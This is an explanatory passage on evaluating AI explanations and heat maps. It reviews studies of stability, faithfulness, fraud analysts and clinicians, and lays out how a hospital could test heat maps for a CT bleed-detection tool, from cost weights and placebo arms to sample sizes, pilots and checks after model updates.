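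Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index that turns stability into a single number:

index = 1 / (1 + average change in the explanation)

The change in the explanation might come from adding noise to the input, duplicating a feature, or moving to the next measurement in a series. If the explanation never changes, the index is 1. If it changes by 1 unit on average, the index is 0.5. The index depends on the units, so one can't compare indices that use different measures of change.

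An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect stability score. Sengupta and colleagues tested one alongside a standard gradient-based attribution method. They measured usefulness by how well each explanation's top-ranked features could predict the outcome, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Explanation | Stability over time | Usefulness |
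|---|---|---|
| Standard attribution | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Same explanation for every input | 1.00 | 0.00 |

They conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. But in the table, the standard attribution was very useful and quite unstable, which gives reason to doubt that stability is necessary.

Sengupta and colleagues also report that features chosen by more stable methods predicted electricity demand better, but the paper's figures don't support this well. On the Norwegian electricity data, a gradient method and a method that shuffles features had almost the same stability under noise, with indices of about 0.50. Yet the gradient method scored 0.72 for usefulness and the shuffling method scored 0.33.

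The index might also help developers choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In the one test that Sengupta and colleagues describe, on simulated electricity data, choosing by the index led to the same checkpoint as the usual method of taking the one with the smallest error, so the resulting model was neither better nor worse. A more informative test would use cases where the two methods choose different checkpoints and compare how those checkpoints perform on new data.

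### Higher faithfulness scores on unfamiliar data

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that faithfulness scores in many cases rose on data unlike the training data, although the researchers had expected them to fall. Models are usually less accurate on such data, so a drop in faithfulness scores is not a reliable warning that accuracy has dropped.

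In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews, then tested it on film reviews too. The table shows the model's F1, a measure of accuracy, and the comprehensiveness of its explanations, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. The explanations came from DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. As a control, the researchers also removed random words.

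| Test reviews | F1 | DeepLIFT | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Whole film reviews | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

F1 fell by 8 to 10 points on the film reviews, while DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness score rose. But the score for random words rose by the same amount, so DeepLIFT was no better than before at finding the important words. Both scores probably rose because the model's confidence was easier to disturb on unfamiliar text. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend comparing every faithfulness score with that of a random explanation.

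This comparison removes the false improvement, but the score still doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, because the difference stays at 0.04. For another method, which uses the model's attention weights, the advantage over random words grew from 0.08 on Yelp to 0.15 on whole film reviews. Looking at the explanations may not reveal the fall either. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that a model's attributions for unfamiliar images look much like those for familiar ones.

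### Training a model to use the right regions

Developers can also use explanations to change a model. If a classifier recognises camels by the desert behind them, it will fail on a camel in a field. Training it to use the animal instead should help it recognise camels against new backgrounds.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, present a method of this kind called ALIGN. It trains two networks in turn. The first marks a region of each image so that the classifier is confident when it sees only that region and unconfident when it sees only the rest. The second is the classifier itself, which learns to reduce roughly

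classification error + λ × mismatch between its heat map and the marked region

where λ sets how much the heat map counts. Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on two collections of photographs, each drawn from several sources, and held some sources back as new domains. They report that it was more accurate than six other methods on both familiar and new sources.

The quality of the marked regions affects how accurate classifiers are. Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside the marked region and measured the accuracy of trained classifiers. All five were more accurate with regions from ALIGN's own network than with those from a general program for outlining objects, which sometimes marked a dog's surroundings instead of the dog. Their mathematical analysis also implies that the marked region can be too small. A classifier that uses only the camel's hump may cope with new backgrounds, but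 it loses information from the legs and head.

ALIGN also scored better than the other methods on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This is weak evidence of better explanations, because the marked regions were trained to have nearly these properties and the heat maps were trained to match the regions. No person checks that the regions show the right thing, so if a metal token predicts pneumonia in the training images, the first network could learn to mark the token.

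Even if ALIGN's gains in accuracy hold up, a hospital or a wildlife researcher may still be unable to judge predictions by whether the heat map marks the right region. In an invented example, training raises a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 85% and the share of heat maps that mark the animal from 60% to 96%. After training, the map marks the animal in 96% of the photographs that the classifier gets right and 93% of those it gets wrong. Checking the map is therefore almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of (0.96 + 0.07) / 2 ≈ 0.52.

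The same problem affects comparisons between models. A classifier trained to produce good heat maps may learn to do so without relying more on the animal. Its heat maps could look better than those of a more accurate classifier that had no such training. A researcher can test whether the training worked by moving the animals to new backgrounds and checking whether the predictions change.

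## How would one build the whole evaluation for a real system?

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding in the brain as they arrive. The on-call radiologist sees the tool's answer, "urgent" or "routine", with its confidence and a heat map, and decides whether to read the scan at once or leave it in the queue. The hospital wants to know whether the heat map is worth showing. The tool and its numbers are invented, but a hospital could run these tests.

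Few researchers have tested explanations on professionals doing their own jobs. Two experiments on payment fraud, with the same analysts and explanation methods, show how much the design of such a test matters.

### What changed when a fraud test became realistic

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, who accepted or declined online purchases that a working fraud model was unsure about. Half of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details and the model's risk score, and finally both of these with an explanation listing the six most influential features. Their accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when they saw the score, and was 57% to 60% when they also saw explanations, so the explanations seemed to undo much of the harm.

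In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran the test again with purchases the analysts hadn't seen. They used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts refer a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.

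Their main measure was the revenue that wrong decisions lose, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. With the weights they chose, it is

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases declined + 3 × value of fraudulent purchases accepted) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

A legitimate purchase counts as four times its price because customers tend to come back. Declining one counts as a loss of only 0.8 times its price, since the customer may pay another way and usually stays with the shop. Accepting a fraudulent purchase is 3.75 times as bad as declining a legitimate one of the same price.

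| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per purchase, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
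| Score and random features | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the second study, the score made analysts more accurate and faster. Most of the time saved came from fewer referrals, each of which counted as ten extra minutes. None of the explanations significantly improved decisions beyond the score, and two of the three significantly slowed the analysts down. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations, even though analysts rated the information as much worse with the placebos.

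The table also shows why accuracy was the wrong measure. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue. Someone who accepted every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would have lost about 13% of the revenue, assuming fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average price.

The second study had only about 75 fraudulent purchases in each condition. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38% with SHAP added, but the margin of error on that difference is about 16 percentage points, so we can't tell whether the explanations made them miss more fraud. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so their effects can't be separated from those of practice. Finally, the researchers chose the weights in the formula after the experiment, although it is safer to choose them beforehand.

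Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier study's gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, report that it was not. Pooling their three explanation methods gives a gain of about 7 points over the score alone, with a margin of error of about 8.

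### The procedure in outline

The hospital can arrange its tests so that the inexpensive ones come first and a bad result saves the cost of the later ones.

| Step | Measure | Comparison | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, decision and costs | Cost of radiologists' mistakes without heat maps | The best result they could achieve | There is too little left to gain |
| Automatic screening | Share of planted faults that the heat maps mark | Random heat maps | The maps miss the faults |
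| Understanding | Accuracy at predicting the tool's answer | No map, and maps from other scans | Real maps do no better |
| Decision experiment | Cost of mistakes, wrong answers accepted, time | No tool, tool alone, and tool with placebo maps | Mistakes cost no less than with the tool alone |
| Warning of errors | AUROC for the tool's errors | Confidence alone | The maps add nothing on new scans |
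| Pilot in use | Urgent scans left waiting, reading time, use of the maps | Shifts with the tool but no maps | More urgent scans wait, or nobody uses the maps |
| Monitoring | Changed answers and changed maps | The previous version on the same scans | The maps fail the screening, or serious new errors appear |

### Users, decision and costs

The hospital first writes down who decides, what they can choose and how bad each mistake is. Here the users are on-call radiologists. If they can ask a colleague for a quick look, the experiment should allow that too, just as the fraud study allowed referrals.

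Suppose the radiologists and emergency doctors agree that leaving an urgent scan in the queue is as bad as ten needless interruptions. Then

cost = 10 × urgent scans left waiting + routine scans read at once

The hospital tries the tool on 1,000 past scans, 100 of which show bleeding. The tool gives 100 wrong answers, missing 15 of the bleeds and flagging 85 routine scans. If leaving an urgent scan waiting counts 10 times as much as reading a routine one immediately, following every answer would give a weighted error total of 10 × 15 + 85 = 235. In a small trial without heat maps, radiologists who see the tool's answer leave 12 urgent scans waiting and read 80 routine ones immediately, for a total of 200.

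Even a perfect heat map could therefore save at most 200 units per 1,000 scans. If it adds 10 seconds to each decision, it would also take nearly three hours of radiologists' time. If the limit were 30 units instead of 200, the hospital could reasonably stop the evaluation here and use the tool without heat maps. The hospital should also repeat the calculation with weights of 5 and 20.

Heat maps may provide only part of the possible improvement in decisions. Guo and colleagues analysed the decision about a biopsy from chest X-rays and found that perfect use of all the information improved the result by about 25% over treating every patient alike. On their own, LIME and SHAP explanations contained only a small part of that information, less than explanations that showed similar cases. None of the explanations added much to the information already reflected in the radiologists' decisions.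 The researchers used a simple program to infer those decisions from written reports, so this is a rough estimate.

### Screening the heat maps

Before taking up radiologists' time, the hospital or the vendor should check whether the heat maps describe the tool at all. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report from a 2025 seminar on experimental design, Stumpf, Teso and Daly also put such checks before any study with users.

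Planting a fault gives the clearest test of whether the maps are faithful. The developers train a copy of the tool on scans in which a small letter appears on most of the images with bleeding. They then add the letter to routine scans and keep 100 for which the copy's answer changes to "urgent". A faithful map should mark the letter on nearly all of these scans. The hospital might require at least 90. It should also check how often random maps of the same size mark the letter, which might be on 5 of the 100. The method should also leave the letter unmarked when a sound copy of the tool ignores it.

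If the maps fail, the developers need another explanation method. A hospital that buys a closed product can't retrain it, but it can ask the vendor for this test. It can also check whether covering the highlighted part of each scan lowers the tool's confidence more than covering a random part of the same size.

### Testing understanding

In the simulation test, radiologists see 40 scans and predict whether the tool answered "urgent" or "routine". As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the two answers are equally common, and half of each are wrong. Radiologists predict some answers without a heat map, some with the real map and some with a map from another scan. Their predictions have to be more accurate with the real maps than in either of the other two conditions.

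A poor result here doesn't necessarily end the project. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that people rarely have to predict a model's output at work, and cite an experiment in which success at this did not predict how much explanations helped with the real task. A heat map might draw a radiologist's eye to a small bleed even if the radiologist has no idea when the tool fails. If the hospital expects its staff to foresee the tool's failures, it should improve the maps or the training. Otherwise, it can drop the claim that staff understand the tool and test their decisions next.

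### Four arms, and why each is necessary

The decision experiment compares four conditions, or arms:

- the scan with no tool
- the scan with the tool's answer and confidence
- the same with the real heat map
- the same with a placebo map, taken from another scan and similar in size and colour

The difference between the first two arms is the tool's effect. The third arm minus the second gives the effect of adding a heat map, and the third minus the fourth shows whether the map's content matters. Placebo maps belong only in experiments with past scans, never in patient care.

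Many studies omit the arm in which people see the AI's predictions without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment with five anaesthetists for comparing predictions plus explanations with no help at all, which can't show what the explanations added. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies with clinicians, reports that 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The heat maps added 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without the predictions-only arm, the study could not have separated their effect from the total gain of 6 points.

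The order of the conditions can also bias the results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without heat maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of that gain might have come from seeing the images a second time. The same doubt applies to *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, in which six intensive care doctors judged each X-ray without a heat map and then immediately looked at it again with one. The hospital should therefore show each radiologist a scan only once, put the conditions in random order, and rotate the scans so that each one appears equally often in every condition.

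Radiologists should also work at their usual screens. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports unexpectedly low accuracy in an online study where participants used personal devices and saw images one at a time, without being able to go back.

### How many radiologists?

If each radiologist works in only one arm, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% level, is

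people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points and the smallest difference worth detecting is 5 points, the study needs 2 × 7.85 × 3² ≈ 141 people per arm. Four arms would need about 565 people, which is more radiologists than almost any hospital could recruit.

The study needs far fewer participants if everyone works in all the arms. The sample-size formula then loses its factor of 2 and uses the standard deviation of the change within each person. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* gives a realistic value. The accuracy of its 76 dermatologists, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% with explanations added. The reported effect size of 0.29 implies that the change had a standard deviation of 2.8 / 0.29 ≈ 9.7 points.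 With explanations added, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

| Difference to detect | Separate groups, people per arm | Everyone in every arm, people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 points | 450 | 95 |
| 5 points | 141 | 30 |
| 10 points | 35 | 10 |

Several hospitals together could realistically recruit 30 radiologists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* had 101 American radiologists assess 20 cases each. The evaluation would need more than 30 if each radiologist saw only a few scans per arm, because luck would then affect the scores more. Radiologists might also learn something from the heat maps and use it in the arms without them, which would make the maps look less useful than they are.

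These figures are for accuracy. The hospital's main measure is cost, so it should use the same formula with the standard deviation of the cost per radiologist, estimated from the small trial.

### Real proportions, or enough errors to study?

The fraud studies suggest using cases in their real proportions, but this leaves very few of the errors that matter most. If each radiologist sees 40 scans per arm, about 4 will show bleeding, and the tool will miss fewer than one of those on average. With 30 radiologists, the experiment would include only about 18 decisions per arm on bleeds the tool missed.

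The hospital can solve this with two sessions. The first uses the real proportions and measures cost and time. The second includes more of the tool's mistakes and measures how often radiologists accept them. Stumpf and colleagues propose something similar for nurses who must choose which patient gets an available intensive care bed. The AI in their design is right 80% of the time, because they worry that a lower rate would make nurses unrealistically suspicious. They report results separately for its right and wrong answers. If 30 radiologists each read 40 scans per arm and the tool is wrong on 20% of them, each arm yields 240 decisions on wrong answers. That is enough to estimate the share of wrong answers radiologists accept to within about 6 percentage points, though the estimate is somewhat less precise after allowing for differences between radiologists.

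Ud Din and colleagues found that only 6 of the 51 medical studies in their review explicitly tested whether explanations made doctors more or less likely to accept an AI's errors. Two of the six found that explanations helped, and two found that they did harm. The review also describes a separate experiment, not among the 51, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

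If radiologists do no better with the real maps than with the tool alone, or if the maps make them accept more missed bleeds, the hospital should switch off the maps and keep the tool, provided the tool itself helps. If radiologists do better with the real maps than with the tool alone, but no better than with the placebo maps, they may just have looked more carefully. A written reminder to check the scan might then work as well, without leading radiologists to think the map is informative.

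### Do the maps warn of errors?

Radiologists may also come to treat a sensible-looking map as a sign that the answer is right. The hospital can test whether such maps do indicate correct answers without recruiting anyone, because it already has the tool's answers, the maps and the final diagnoses for 1,000 scans. It scores each map, for instance by the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the brain, and checks whether the score predicts errors better than the tool's confidence does.

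With 100 errors in the 1,000 scans, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the true value could be from 0.59 to 0.71. It would be hard to detect a small improvement over the model's confidence. For the 15 missed bleeds alone, the margin is about 0.15, and reducing it to 0.06 would take about 6,700 scans.

If the score adds nothing, the hospital can still show the maps, as long as the decision experiment supported them. But the hospital should teach radiologists that a neat map is no reason to accept a "routine" answer.

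### The pilot

The tool should first run for a few weeks without anyone seeing its answers, so that the hospital can check its accuracy on current patients. The hospital then randomly assigns each shift to use the tool with or without heat maps. It records how many urgent scans are left waiting, how long decisions take and how often radiologists open the maps.

Field tests are rare, and their results conflict. Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and found only four with real or nearly real patients in a clinical workflow, although elsewhere they call one of these the only real-world deployment. In that study, 45 emergency doctors received predictions with heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses. Because the doctors received both together, this result is stronger evidence about the whole system than about the maps.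 Another of the four studies reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres.

A pilot in one hospital will detect only serious harm. Suppose 12% of urgent scans wait when the maps aren't used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with the maps, the hospital needs about 330 urgent scans in each condition, which takes almost seven months at 100 urgent scans a month.

The pilot also needs a rule for stopping early, such as halting if 20 or more of the first 100 urgent scans in the heat-map shifts have to wait. If the true rate were still 12%, this would happen only about 1.5% of the time. However, the rule would detect a real rise to 20% only about half the time, so a senior radiologist should also review each delayed case.

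The pilot can also show how habits develop. One fraud analyst said they would stop using explanations that didn't make sense, and another expected to get faster after learning to trust the explanations. The analysts got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, but at work they regularly learn which ones were wrong. The hospital should therefore compare the last weeks of the pilot with the first.

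### After each model update

An update can change which scans the tool gets wrong even if its accuracy stays about the same. To detect this, the hospital runs every new version on a fixed set of 1,000 scans that the developers never use for training.

Suppose an update corrects 35 of the old version's errors and introduces 25 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, which could easily be chance. But radiologists who had learned where the old version failed now face 25 mistakes they don't expect. Someone should look at those 25 scans one by one. If the new version misses several bleeds of a kind the old one caught, the hospital should keep the old version.

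The heat maps need their own check, since an equally accurate model may rely on different parts of the image. The hospital has to repeat the planted-fault test on a copy of the new version. It also compares the old and new maps for scans where the model's answer stayed the same. If running the explanation method twice on the old version gives an average overlap of 0.9, but the overlap between versions is 0.4, the maps have changed substantially. What radiologists learned from the old maps may no longer apply, so a small group should repeat the simulation test before the update goes live. If the model's errors have also changed, the hospital needs to repeat the decision experiment.

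Between updates, the hospital can track how often radiologists overrule the tool. If they normally overrule it on 10% of 1,000 scans a month, the monthly rate will vary between about 8% and 12% by chance alone. A larger rise may mean that the scanner or the patients have changed. A fall can be just as worrying. If the tool is wrong on 10% of scans and radiologists overrule it on 2%, they are correcting at most a fifth of its errors.

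Stumpf and colleagues note that audits can take place at regular intervals or after something has gone wrong. There is little evidence on how frequent audits need to be. None of the 51 studies in the medical review examined whether clinicians learn over time when to rely on the AI, or whether they gradually stop paying attention to explanations.

### What a small team can leave out

A single hospital with eight radiologists can't carry out this whole evaluation. Even if every radiologist works in every arm, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The hospital can still do useful work if it limits its claims to what a study of that size can support.

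| If the team skips | It can no longer claim that |
|---|---|
| The simulation test | radiologists understand the tool |
| The placebo arm | the content of the maps made the difference |
| The decision experiment | the maps improve decisions |
| The test against confidence | a sensible map makes an answer more likely to be right |
| The pilot | the results hold in everyday work |
| Checks after updates | the results apply to the current version |

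The simulation test should probably be dropped first, because the hospital cares more about decisions than about predicting the tool. The placebo arm comes next, because it explains why maps help, which matters less to a hospital than whether they do. There is little reason to skip setting the costs, which takes a meeting or two, or the automatic screening, which takes mostly computer time. A team that runs any decision experiment should keep the arm with the tool alone, since without it the experiment can't measure the effect of the heat maps.

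Online lay participants are suitable for testing a product for patients who read their own radiology reports, but they can't show whether a heat map helps a radiologist find a bleed. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 people to no AI, predictions alone or predictions with explanations. They report that explanations helped people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and their sample is large enough to detect small effects.

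A team that can't run the decision experiment can instead show radiologists the tool's answer with a calibrated confidence score, and keep the heat maps for developers, who can use them to look for faults. The team then doesn't need to claim that heat maps improve decisions, but it still has to test the tool itself and check every update.
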